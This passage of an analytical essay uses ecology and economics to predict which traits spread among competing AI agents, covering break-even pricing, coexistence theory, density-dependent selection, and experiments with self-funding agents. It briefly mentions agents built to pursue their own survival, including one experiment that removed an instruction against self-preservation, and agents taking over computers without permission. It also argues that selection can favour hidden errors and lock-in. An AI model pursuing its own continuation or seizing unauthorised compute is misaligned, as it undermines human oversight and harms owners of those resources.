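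All eight learners compete in every round, whatever the conditions, so they do not avoid crowded conditions in the way Li's comparison with ecology suggests. A high index does not show that they have divided the conditions among themselves either, because all eight could specialise in the same one. Li acknowledges this when discussing an environment with only one condition. However, the learners used 87% of the available methods between them, which is better evidence of a division of labour.

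In real markets, losers learn from winners, which makes agents more alike. Cline, for example, adopted much of what Roo Code had built. Li expects specialisation to weaken if several learners can win each round, but did not test this. Li's result applies best where one agent gets each job and the losers never find out why they lost. Elsewhere, the bacteria are better evidence that competition produces specialists, because they evolved without an imposed rule that only winners could improve.

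### Signs that a niche is closing

A single agent can close a niche by occupying it. *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms* (Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues, 2007) tested vials that started with resident specialists and a hundredth as many smooth newcomers. After three days, the newcomers had produced new wrinkly spreaders in 30 of the 36 communities without a resident wrinkly spreader, and in none of the 33 with one. One kind of resident wrinkly spreader blocked new ones as well as several kinds did. Resident wrinkly spreaders also stopped the newcomers from producing fuzzy spreaders, so a strong incumbent may close a neighbouring niche too.

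New varieties can appear even as a niche becomes crowded. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* reports that the presence of another species slowed diversification, and an earlier study found that natural microbial communities also constrained it. In another experiment, competition between closely related strains promoted diversification. A burst of specialised agents could therefore mean that competition between similar agents is driving them to specialise.

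A fall in the number of new designs is another possible sign, but it is hard to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, counted 125 named designs for AI models between 2012 and 2024 and fitted an S-shaped growth curve to them. The curve levels off at about 142, which would mean that 88% of the possible designs had appeared. But invention had slowed before, between peaks in 2017 and 2021, so a temporary slowdown can look like a permanent limit. The count also covers model designs rather than deployed agents, and a single design can support agents in many niches.

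For agents, it is more useful to look at how the next entrant fares. If capable newcomers win few users while many people still have no agent, the niche is probably still open and the newcomers don't meet the need. If nearly everyone has an agent and newcomers still win few users, the incumbent has pre-empted the niche, and its incidental traits are likely to persist. If newcomers grow mainly by taking the incumbent's users, and customers start to switch over small price cuts, the niche is becoming a saturated role. Selection on cost and polish should then strengthen, even if the first agent still has the most users.

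## Predict what spreads in a saturated role

In a saturated role, a forecaster needs to know whether the best agent will displace its close substitutes, and which traits make it the best. Ecologists answer both questions with a rule for organisms that live on one shared resource, and it can be restated for agents in terms of price. Real firms have fit the rule only loosely, so forecasters should apply it carefully even in a market that looks highly competitive.

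### The type that can live on the least

In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause ran laboratory tests of a mathematical theory of competition by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) credits him with popularising the competitive exclusion principle, the hypothesis that species can coexist only if they differ in their needs. Simon Levin later generalised it, showing that in a large class of models the number of species that can stably coexist is no greater than the number of limiting factors. Limiting factors are things that independently affect how fast the species' populations grow, such as nutrients or predators.

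The principle doesn't identify the loser. The ecologist David Tilman did so with R* ("R-star"), the lowest level of a resource at which a species can maintain its numbers. *Species pool distributions along functional trade-offs shape plant productivity–diversity relationships* gives a simple version, in which a plant species grows at this rate:

growth rate = fR − m

R is the amount of the resource available, f is how efficiently the species turns it into growth, and m is the rate at which the species loses tissue. Growth is zero when R equals m/f, so R* = m/f.

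Suppose two species share a field, and R* for nitrate is 3 units for the first and 2 for the second. Both grow while the soil holds more than 3 units, using up nitrate as they do. Once the level falls below 3, the first species starts to shrink. The second keeps growing until only 2 units remain, and this depletion alone is enough to displace the first.

Experiments mostly support the rule. *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition* reports an 11-year test with six prairie plants. The researchers grew each species alone to find out how little nitrate and light it could live on, then planted eight pairs. In six pairs, one species needed less of both and excluded the other. In the other two, one species needed less nitrate and the other less light, and both survived, although that doesn't prove they survived because of the trade-off. *Ecology and evolution of competitive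 trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75% of tests supported Tilman's theory. Of 25 phytoplankton studies, 23 strongly supported it. Much less is known about natural communities, where conditions keep changing.

### An agent's break-even price

Buyers' money keeps agents running in a saturated role. The equivalent of R* is an agent's break-even price, which is the monthly cost of running one copy divided by the number of tasks buyers accept and pay for each month.

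Suppose a fast agent costs $9,000 a month per copy and completes 30,000 accepted tasks, while a frugal one costs $5,000 and completes 20,000. They break even at 30 cents and 25 cents per task. An extra copy costs the same to set up for either agent, and both makers spend their profits on more copies.

| Price per accepted task | Fast agent's monthly profit per copy | Frugal agent's monthly profit per copy |
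|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| 40 cents | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 30 cents | $0 | $1,000 |
| 25 cents | −$1,500 | $0 |

At 50 cents the fast agent earns more, so its maker can expand more quickly. But as both makers add copies, they have to cut prices to find enough buyers. Below 40 cents the frugal agent earns more. Below 30 cents the fast agent loses money on every copy, so its maker starts to withdraw copies, while the frugal agent's maker can keep adding them until the price reaches 25 cents. The frugal agent therefore wins, even though the fast agent could spread more quickly at first.

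Which traits lower the break-even price depends on what buyers notice, because the calculation counts accepted tasks. Suppose an agent costs 20 cents per attempt and gets one answer in five wrong. Its maker could add a check that costs 2 cents per attempt and cuts errors to one answer in twenty. If buyers spot every error and refuse to pay for it, the check lowers the break-even price from 25 cents to 23.2 cents, so checking should spread. If they spot only a quarter of the errors, the check raises the break-even price from 21.1 cents to 22.3 cents, so the agent that skips it should win. In the arithmetic experiment, the market that charged for text was an extreme case, since nobody refused a wrong answer.

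The comparison with plants has limits. A plant can't survive for long when its limiting resource is below its R*, but investors can keep an agent on the market below its break-even price for years, as xAI did for a time when it gave away Grok Code Fast 1. A forecaster should therefore calculate the break-even price without the subsidy and estimate how long the subsidy will last. Buyers may also pay more for an agent they prefer, whereas nitrate is equally available to every root that reaches it.

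### How weaker types survive

Nature contains far more variety than the exclusion principle seems to allow. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that most lakes have many times more species of algae than they have limiting nutrients. Coding agents present a similar puzzle, since a single buyer's guide lists 36 of them.

The ecologist Peter Chesson sorted the possible explanations into two kinds. In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), equalising mechanisms reduce the differences in overall competitive ability between species. Stabilising mechanisms make each species compete more with its own kind than with others, so that it does better when it is rare. For two species, coexistence requires:

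ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ is niche overlap, which runs from 0 when the species share nothing to 1 when they need exactly the same things. The ratio κ₁/κ₂ compares their average competitive abilities. Ecologists often call it the fitness ratio, a name that *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) describes as potentially misleading. The ratio isn't the same as relative growth in users.

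Two competitors with an overlap of 0.5 can both survive even if one is nearly twice as able as the other. With an overlap of 0.9, an advantage of just over 11% is enough to exclude the weaker one. With complete overlap, the condition for coexistence fails even if the two are equal, so equalising mechanisms can't secure coexistence by themselves, as *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) explains. A maker that matches a stronger rival's price may slow its own agent's decline, but to stop the decline, the agent needs some buyers whom the rival serves less well, such as hospitals that want an agent to run on their own computers.

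Overlap and ability are hard to change separately. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* describes a criticism from 2019 that equalising and stabilising mechanisms depend on each other. For example, running the hospital version on a customer's computers reduces overlap but probably costs more per task. Nobody has measured ρ for a pair of AI agents, so the inequality is more useful for reasoning about a market than for calculating its outcome.

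Coexistence can be uncommon even where two resources are available. In *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness*, Zhang and Becks (2025) grew 12 species of green algae separately and measured how each used nitrate, ammonium and phosphorus. From these measurements they predicted the make-up of 960 mixed communities with an average accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 53.5% for a model that shuffled the species' shares at random. They also checked every pair against two of Tilman's rules for coexistence, which require that a different resource limits each species and that each consumes more of the resource that limits it. Only 8 of the 66 pairs could coexist when the algae needed both nitrate and phosphorus, and 15 could when the algae were able to use either nitrate or ammonium.

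Money from two groups of customers is interchangeable, like the nitrate and ammonium, because an agent can cover its costs with either. Two agents may therefore coexist if each depends mainly on a different group, but the algae results suggest that coexistence is far from guaranteed even with two groups. Zhang and Becks also cite theoretical work in which competition for interchangeable resources makes species more different, while competition for resources they all need makes them more alike. If every buyer insists on both accuracy and speed, the surviving agents may likewise converge on the same design.

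Ecologists often test for coexistence without identifying the resources, a task Levin expected to be "extremely difficult". They check whether each species can increase when it is rare and the others are established, as most of the bacterial types did in Rainey and Travisano's vials. A forecaster can look for the same pattern among agents. If a small agent tends to gain users while its larger rival is established, and the larger one would also gain users if it became the small one, something is stabilising the mix. Clark and colleagues warn that passing this test does not guarantee coexistence when many species are present.

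Two types that look equally good may also differ in ways that are easy to overlook. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes two kinds of phytoplankton with nearly the same R* for phosphorus. Their shares settled at the same mix from very different starting points, rather than drifting at random as theory suggested, because the two used different parts of the light spectrum. If two agents with similar prices and benchmark scores keep returning to the same shares after outages or price changes, a forecaster should look for a difference that the scores don't measure.

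### Markets as selectors of firms

Economists have long argued that markets select firms as nature selects species. Armen Alchian made the case in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that nobody can know in advance which decision will earn the most, but that firms with losses disappear and firms with profits survive, whether they planned well, copied a successful rival or were lucky. A firm needs only to make a profit to survive, not the largest profit possible.

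Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a firm that behaves very differently from a profit-maximiser will tend to lose money and close, so economists can predict behaviour by treating surviving firms as if they maximised profit, even if no manager ever does the calculation. The Fresh Economic Thinking blog essay *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* makes the same point by comparing a market of perfectly rational firms with one where firms choose at random and the unprofitable ones fail. Someone who sees only the survivors can't easily tell the two markets apart.

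Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that Friedman's conclusion needs several conditions that competition doesn't guarantee. A firm that profited from a policy must keep following it, or selection has nothing stable to act on. The firm must also expand, but a profitable firm may pay its owners instead. The market can select only among policies that firms have tried, based on how they performed under conditions that have arisen. If no firm maximises profit, the market will favour the best of the policies in use, which may be a poor one when conditions change.

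*Corporate performances and market selection* (2010) supports Winter's point about expansion. In large samples of French and Italian industrial firms, the more efficient ones earned persistently higher profits, but neither efficiency nor profit had much connection with growth. Efficient firms seem to have used much of their advantage to earn more per sale rather than to win more customers.

Some of these objections are weaker for AI agents. An exact copy of an agent follows the same policy as the original until the next update. A maker can also start a thousand more copies in minutes if it can get the computing power, whereas a factory may take years to build. Winter's point about untried policies is stronger for AI agents, because many of them run on the same few models.

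### Where improvement comes from

An industry's average productivity can rise because existing firms improve (the "within" part), because more productive existing firms gain market share from less productive ones ("between"), because better firms enter, or because worse firms leave. Economists separate these four parts with a decomposition that also works for a trait such as accuracy.

Suppose four agents appear in a market over a year. Average accuracy, weighted by each agent's share of tasks, rises from 80% to 86%. The calculation weights each change in share by how far the agent's accuracy is above or below 83%, the midpoint of the two averages.

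| Agent | Share of tasks | Accuracy | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, updated by its maker | 50% to 50% | 80% to 84% | Within: 0.5 × 4 = +2.0 |
| B, unchanged | 30% to 40% | 90% | Between: 0.1 × (90 − 83) = +0.7 |
| C, withdrawn | 20% to 0% | 65% | Exit: −0.2 × (65 − 83) = +3.6 |
| D, new | 0% to 10% | 80% | Entry: 0.1 × (80 − 83) = −0.3 |

The between and exit parts correspond roughly to the selection term of the Price equation, and the within part to change inside a lineage. Entry has no counterpart in the equation unless the entrant is a copy of an existing agent. In this example, withdrawing one bad agent raised accuracy more than all the other changes combined. A study of only the surviving agents would miss that effect.

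In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) applied a version of this method to 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They measured productivity as value added per worker, which is a firm's revenue minus its non-labour costs, divided by its number of employees. They could examine only the within and between parts because their data didn't distinguish firms that closed from firms that stopped reporting. The table gives the median across industries for each country. The last column shows how much of the variation in firms' sales growth was associated with differences in productivity.

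| Country | Share of productivity growth due to shifts between incumbents | Variation in sales growth associated with productivity |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 9% | 15% |

Nearly all the improvement came from individual firms becoming more productive. Germany's figure is negative because, in the median industry, employment shifted slightly towards less productive firms. Competition was no more selective in Britain and America, although many economists would expect their markets to be harsher. No particular industry stood out across countries either. In textiles, shifts between firms produced 57% of productivity growth in France but had a negative effect in the other three countries.

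These results are hard to reconcile with a simple R* rule. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. If the two had been selling the same thing to the same buyers, the weaker firm should have struggled to survive. Yet a firm's productivity level explained almost none of its sales growth. Nearly all the association between productivity and growth came from recent changes in productivity, so a firm that was improving tended to grow even if it was still well behind the leaders. This association may also exaggerate selection, because omitted influences such as research spending could raise both productivity and sales.

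Dosi and colleagues suggest that the industries they studied were defined too broadly. A Fiat 500 doesn't compete with an Audi A4, and neither competes with a Ferrari. Selection may be strong among small cars and among sports cars, yet not show up in a comparison of productivity across all carmakers. Nobody has tested this explanation on their data, which would require figures for individual products. But it is plausible, and it is a good reason to run the diversion test before predicting exclusion among "coding agents" or "research agents" as a whole.

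The missing entries and exits also matter, because about half of new firms in the countries that earlier researchers studied closed within five years. Studies disagree about how much this turnover adds to productivity. Much of market selection may happen when young firms close, and selection among the survivors may be weaker.

Value added per worker is also a flawed measure of efficiency, because it includes prices. Suppose one agent completes 100 tasks per dollar of computing and charges 2 cents a task, while another completes 80 and charges 3 cents. The first is more efficient, but the second brings in $2.40 per dollar of computing and the first only $2.00. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American industries with separate data on quantities and prices. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less,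 so studies that used revenue had confused the effects of efficiency and strong demand on survival, and had understated both. Their results suggest that markets select for profitability, which depends on both efficiency and demand, rather than for productivity alone.

*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017), by contrast, found that among newly founded American firms, more productive ones were more likely to survive, while profitability seemed to make no significant difference. The studies may still be compatible, because young firms often accept losses while they build up sales, and investors keep many of them going. Differences in fitness explained only a modest part of the variation in closures. Selection on growth was stronger in services, low-technology industries and less concentrated industries.

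Foster and colleagues' result is the better guide for established agents. It implies that a forecaster can predict the outcome from break-even price alone only if buyers will pay the same for every agent. Otherwise, the agent with the largest gap between what buyers will pay and what it costs to run has the advantage, so agents with a friendlier tone could displace agents that are cheaper to run.

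### A simulated market for answers

*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the system that performs best in isolation also wins the most users. Seven language models answered 500 factual questions. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored highest, at 60.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 42.5. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 27.6.

They then simulated ten users, each with preferences among the models. In every round, five users each received a question and chose a model, usually one they liked but occasionally another. A right answer strengthened the user's preference for that model, and a wrong one weakened it. Six models competed for the first 100 rounds, or 500 questions. The seventh joined for the next 100 rounds.

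Kim and colleagues ran this market twice, once with Qwen3 as the latecomer and once with DeepSeek. They compared the results with each model's "fair share", its score divided by the total of all seven scores. The table shows the shares in the second half, when all seven models were present.

| Model | Fair share | Share when Qwen3 joined late | Share when DeepSeek joined late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
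| Kimi K2.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.2% |

Both models were latecomers, and Qwen3 took more than its fair share while DeepSeek took slightly less. Before they arrived, the concentration index (the sum of squared percentage shares) was 1,941 in Qwen3's market and 3,177 in DeepSeek's. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a newcomer struggles to win its fair share in an already concentrated market.

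The experiment can't establish that, because the entrant and the market's concentration changed together. DeepSeek's market was concentrated because Qwen3, the strongest model, was already in it with 51.6% of the questions. DeepSeek's shortfall was also only about six questions out of 500, and chance would typically have moved its total by seven or eight even if every choice had been independent. The choices weren't independent, since the same ten users made all of them, and Kim and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs. A better test would repeatedly send the same newcomer into both a concentrated and an unconcentrated market.

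The second half of the two runs gives a more informative comparison, because both markets then had the same seven models. DeepSeek's share was almost the same whether it was there from the start (11.6%) or arrived late (12.0%). Qwen3 took 57.8% when it started in the market, but only 36.0% when it arrived late. Kimi took 29.4% where it had a head start on Qwen3, but only 15.8% where it had none. This looks like a priority effect, but the evidence is only suggestive because each market was run once. The effect might also have faded with more time, because users in the first market had had half as long to discover Qwen3.

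In both runs, the models at the bottom did worse than their scores implied. When Qwen3 arrived, Kimi's share stayed at 29.4%, and Qwen3's whole share came from the five weaker models. None of the five disappeared, but that may be because users kept trying other models now and then, which could be enough to preserve a share of 2% or 3%. Real buyers could eliminate such models if they stopped experimenting, or keep them in use for longer if they had fixed habits.

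Real buyers also lack some of the simulated users' advantages. Those users knew at once whether an answer was right, paid nothing for it, and could change models without any work.

### When small advantages decide the outcome

A small advantage decides the outcome when it attracts many buyers quickly. If one agent's use grows 2% a month faster than its only rival's, its share takes just over nine years to rise from 50% to 90%. At 20% a month, it takes one year. An advantage that shifts share slowly will often end with the next update, because few agents stay unchanged for nine years. Leading model versions on OpenRouter typically lost half their share within about twelve weeks.

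Routing software can produce something close to pure exclusion. If a router sends every task to the cheapest agent that scores at least 90% on a test, an agent that is 1% cheaper can win all the work within seconds. A higher score wins no extra work, so agents should converge on scores just above 90% at the lowest possible cost. If the test misses some kind of error, agents that save money by making that error should spread. Human buyers on OpenRouter respond much less sharply to price, so small price differences matter less when people choose the agent themselves.

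Switching costs protect weaker agents. A company that sends 10,000 tasks a month to an agent might need $2,000 of engineering work to move to a cheaper one. If it expects the cheaper agent to stay ahead for three months, or 30,000 tasks, moving saves money only if the new agent is more than 6.7 cents cheaper per task. If the company only has to change a model name, at a cost of $20 in staff time, a saving of 0.07 cents per task is enough. Rapid progress produces better rivals more often, but it also shortens the time in which a buyer can recover the cost of moving to one.

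The protection covers existing customers but not new ones. If 5% of a weaker agent's customers leave each month for unrelated reasons, and every new customer chooses the rival, the weaker agent loses half its customers in about 14 months. Its maker can use that time to install a better model or copy the rival's features. Most of the improvement would then come from surviving agents getting better, as it did among the manufacturers.

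When switching agents is hard, different traits spread. What buyers notice in a trial matters more, because they can still choose freely then, and faults that appear months later matter less. Makers also gain from features that make leaving harder, such as storing a company's working notes in a form that only their agent can read. Such features are therefore likely to spread even if customers would rather not have them, unless buyers ask before signing how hard it would be to leave.

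An early lead can also lower an agent's break-even price. Hadfield and Koh describe a possible feedback loop in which agents generate training data as they work, and their makers use it to improve every copy. Suppose each doubling of use cuts the cost per task by 10%. A rival with a quarter of the users and a design that is 5% cheaper at the same scale would have a break-even price about 17% higher than the leader's. The R* rule would then correctly predict that the leader wins, but the leader's traits would spread because of its early start. If the loop is weak, or the rival can buy equally good data, the cheaper design should win once buyers can switch freely.

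## Predict what spreads when resources are expanding

When resources are expanding, an agent can grow without taking anything from a rival, but the agents that grow fastest still gain share. Selection therefore favours fast growth, even in agents too wasteful to survive where all the available resources are already in use. A forecaster needs to know how long the expansion will last as well as which agents are growing fastest.

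### Fast growers and frugal ones

Selection is density-dependent when the traits it favours change with how crowded the population is. The ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson developed the best-known version of this idea in the 1960s. *Contrasting patterns of density‐dependent selection at different life stages* explains that they expected selection to favour fast reproduction in new or small populations (r-selection) and tolerance of crowding in large, established ones (K-selection).

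*Variation in the life history strategy underlies functional diversity of tumors* describes a direct test with a line of human cancer cells. The researchers kept one population sparse for about 200 generations and another crowded for about 130, then mixed them at low and high density. Each population outcompeted the other at the density it had been kept at.

The letters r and K come from a standard equation for population growth. For two types of agent that share the same resources, it gives:

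growth of a type = rN(1 − total/K)

N is the number of copies of that type, r is its maximum growth rate, and K is the total at which it stops growing. The total counts both types. Suppose a fast type has r = 1 per month and K = 100. A frugal type has r = 0.5 per month and K = 150, because its lower running costs let it keep growing in a more crowded market.

| Total copies | Fast type's monthly growth rate | Frugal type's monthly growth rate |
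|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | 70% | 40% |
| 75 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 0% | 17% |
| 150 | −50% | 0% |

The fast type gains share while the total is below 75, and the frugal type gains share above that. If the market starts with one copy of each, the fast type's share peaks at 86% after 5.6 months. The two types are equally common after about 16 months, and by month 24 the fast type's share is below 10%. The frugal type eventually replaces it completely, because the fast type shrinks whenever the total is above 100.

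### When capacity keeps rising

The fast type's lead lasts longer if K keeps rising. Suppose both types' K grows at the same continuous rate, g. A type that has the market to itself will eventually grow at that rate too. If g is 0.4 a month, the fast type alone settles at 60% of its current K. A few copies of the frugal type entering a market that crowded would grow at only 0.3 a month, so their share would fall towards zero even as their numbers rose.

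If g is only 0.1, the fast type settles at 90% of its K. At that level the frugal type grows at 0.2 and takes over. The dividing line is g = 0.25, or about 28% a month with compounding, which is the rate at which both types grow when the total is 75. If resources expand faster than that, the market stays too empty for the frugal type to catch up.

The 0.25 figure depends on the invented values of r and K. In a real market, the important comparison is between how fast resources grow and how fast agents could grow without constraints. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew about 29-fold in the year to November 2026, or roughly 32% a month, but that measures use, not how much more use the market could support.

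Rising capacity has the same effect on shares in this model as removing a fixed fraction of every type each month, since both leave room for growth. Abreu, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition*, tested the effect of removal by growing five species of soil bacteria in pairs and moving a small part of each mixture to fresh broth every day. When they moved a tenth, the slower-growing species excluded the faster one in seven of the ten pairs, and the two species coexisted in the other three. When they moved less, which left more room to grow, the advantage shifted towards the faster species. One slow grower disappeared at a dilution it could have survived on its own.

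At intermediate dilutions, one pair of bacterial species coexisted, and in another pair the outcome depended on which species had been more common at the start, whereas in the worked model the winner switches abruptly from one type of agent to the other. A forecaster should therefore expect a period in which both fast and frugal agents survive, or in which an early lead matters more than either trait.

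### The edge of a spreading population

The model treats the market as one place, but an expanding population often has an outer edge. The fastest movers reach it first and breed with one another, because slower individuals haven't arrived yet. Their offspring tend to be faster still. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, call this spatial sorting. It can make a trait common at the edge even if the trait doesn't improve survival or reproduction.

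Their main evidence comes from invasive species such as the cane toad. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* reports that the toads move relatively little in their native range and in Hawaii, where people introduced them. In northern Australia, where they have been spreading for 80 years, toads at the front travel much farther each day, and their captive-raised offspring inherit some of this tendency. Without the comparison with the native range, the Australian pattern could have meant that toads behind the front had slowed down. According to *Living on the Edge*, a review of invasion fronts, changes such as longer limbs and greater endurance increased the speed of the Australian invasion fourfold.

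Something similar can happen without mating when developers copy the agents already in a new market. Suppose half of all agents are easy to install, and both kinds double in number over a year. If 40% of the new easy-to-install copies and 10% of the other new copies go to industries that had no agents before, 80% of the agents in those industries will be easy to install, but the overall share will still be 50%. Someone who surveyed only those industries would wrongly conclude that the trait had spread. Its overall share will rise if those industries later grow faster than the rest or supply the agents that other developers copy.

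Sorting requires some kind of distance between customers. For example, hospitals may hear about agents from other hospitals, and a supplier may need local staff to enter a new country. If every new customer instead chooses from the same online list, the market has no edge where sorting can occur.

Chance has a large effect at the edge of an expansion, because a few early arrivals can be the ancestors of everything beyond it. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* compared experimental invasions where sorting could happen with others where the researchers prevented it by shuffling individuals. After ten generations, the sorted invasions had spread 8.9% farther on average, but their speeds varied 41 times as much between invasions. The two slowest invasions were both sorted ones. An agent that dominates one new region may therefore have been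 lucky. Success in several regions that it entered separately would be much better evidence of selection.

### Competition for unclaimed stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what a very long race at a frontier would favour. The paper is about settling other stars, but Hanson suggests that similar reasoning may apply to companies exploring new product designs.

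In Hanson's model, a colony grows until it can launch seeds, which travel to other stars and found new colonies. Most seeds fail on the way. If each colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, the average colony at the empty leading edge founds N/A others. While N/A is above one, some colonists can leave earlier, or build faster seeds that take more resources, and still found at least one colony each. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until colonists have no spare growth left to give up for speed, and each colony at the edge founds only one other on average, however many seeds it launches.

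Colonists at the edge would therefore give up a great deal for anything that kept them there. If the risk of destruction is the same at every point of a journey, halving that risk reduces A to its square root, so a million of the hardier seeds can do as well as a trillion ordinary ones. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists take the resources that support rapid growth, leave the rest, and have little reason to stay and build anything lasting.

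This conclusion assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so whoever arrives first takes it. It also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that the race has lasted long enough for selection to determine behaviour at the edge, and that technology has stopped improving. Hanson acknowledges that the paper barely covers slower waves of colonists with other values, and calls for work on property rights and coordination. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour.

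*Space races* gives another reason for doubt. If colonists make very long jumps, selection has few generations in which to act, so they may follow different strategies. Likewise, selection has less time to act if a boom in agents ends after three rounds of copying than if it lasts for thirty.

Even over a long expansion, a cautious practice disadvantages an agent only to the extent that it slows growth. Suppose two agents double their users every ten weeks, but one launches a week late because its maker ran extra safety tests. It will have about 7% fewer users than its rival as long as both keep growing at that pace. If each doubling instead takes it a week longer, it will have half its rival's users after 110 weeks and a quarter after 220. Tests that a maker runs once are therefore much more likely to survive an expansion than checks it repeats for every new customer.

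### Compute, capital and new customers

New customers are the closest match to Hanson's unclaimed stars. When many companies are buying their first agent, selection favours agents that are easy to find, quick to install and usable without training. An agent that would be cheaper over a year may still lose if it takes a month to set up and its rival takes an hour. The comparison is weaker where customers can easily switch, because the first agent to arrive then gains only a temporary advantage.

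Compute, on the other hand, has owners, and an agent normally has to pay to get more of it. Growth in supply therefore favours agents that quickly turn spending on compute into revenue, and makers that can raise money in advance. A maker with a long-term contract may have reserved the next data centre before a faster-growing rival can bid. Hanson's assumption of unclaimed resources doesn't fit an ordinary cloud market, though it would fit agents that took over computers without permission.

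Investors fund whatever they expect to grow. While capital is plentiful, a maker can sell below cost and use its growth in users to raise more money. Agents that demonstrate well and attract sign-ups quickly may then spread even if customers would not pay the full cost of the service. A forecaster can test for this by comparing growth among customers who pay full price with growth among those on free or discounted plans.

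These resources may not grow together. If compute runs short while many potential users still have no agent, agents that complete more tasks per unit of compute gain the advantage. The forecast should be based on whichever resource is limiting growth.

### Agents that must pay their own running costs

Some developers have built agents meant to fund themselves, which would tie an agent's survival directly to its income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, say an agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts. They think self-supporting agents could appear soon, but acknowledge little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions.

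In the most detailed test of whether agents can support themselves, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents a starting balance of $600 each and let them act online without assigned tasks. The agents ran on several companies' models. Every model call reduced an agent's balance, and an empty balance counted as death. None of the six earned enough to keep going, so from May 9 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

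The first income came around day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent named sami, enough to cover eight hours of the allowance. The researchers had also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures, and removed a standing instruction not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues attribute the low earnings both to the agents' limited ability to direct their own work and to an internet built for humans, with phone checks and other barriers to sign-up. The agents used models available in spring 2026, and later models may earn more.

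The researchers' own record to mid-June shows that sami, like the other agents, depended on the allowance. A popular account, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, wrongly says that five agents ran out of money while sami survived by freelancing. Because the allowance kept unprofitable agents running, the experiment shows how hard it was for agents to earn money, but not which traits selection would favour if some succeeded.

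Spore.fun, a project launched in December 2024, did include inheritance. Hu and Rong (2025) explain in *Spore in the Wild* that each agent issued a cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. An agent whose token reached a total market value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose token did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down. The four generations after the original agent had two, six, four and one members. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

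The original agent's money came from people trading its token rather than from customers paying for work. Speculators rushed to buy the first two offspring's tokens almost as soon as they appeared, which suggests that publicity affected success more than inherited traits did. Automated traders also bought up new tokens at launch, and the defences against them included a hastily written patch, which was a product of design rather than selection. With only 13 offspring, luck would be hard to rule out in any case.

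Promoters have made larger claims. Sigil, who created the Conway Automaton, describes it as an agent that stops existing if it cannot pay for its computer. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands of these agents are running and can drain $1,000 of server credit within minutes. Neither account gives earnings figures, so neither shows that any of these agents has broken even.

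Records of automated payments suggest that little money is available to such agents so far. Much of the evidence concerns x402, which lets software pay for a web request with digital currency. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports that a headline figure of $24 million a month fell to $1.6 million after an analyst counted only payments visible on blockchains and removed wash trades, in which people move money between their own accounts. As an investor, a16z crypto has an interest in a larger number, which makes the correction more credible. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted total of $15.0 million from May 2025 to April 2026.

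Even the adjusted figures include payments by ordinary scripts. Hodge (2026) examined $52.7 million of x402 payments made since May 2025 in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis by the blockchain company TRM Labs. Hodge screened out self-payments and other suspicious patterns, which left about half. Of that half, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents, depending on how strict the test was. Hodge notes that the test may miss agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price.

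Hodge estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test. If an agent cost $15 a day to run, $11,000 a month would support at most about 24 self-funding agents. Agents could also sell to people or receive money in other ways, so 24 is not a limit on how many could exist. But the estimate provides no evidence that a large number already fund themselves with payments from other agents.

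### When capable agents make crowding worse

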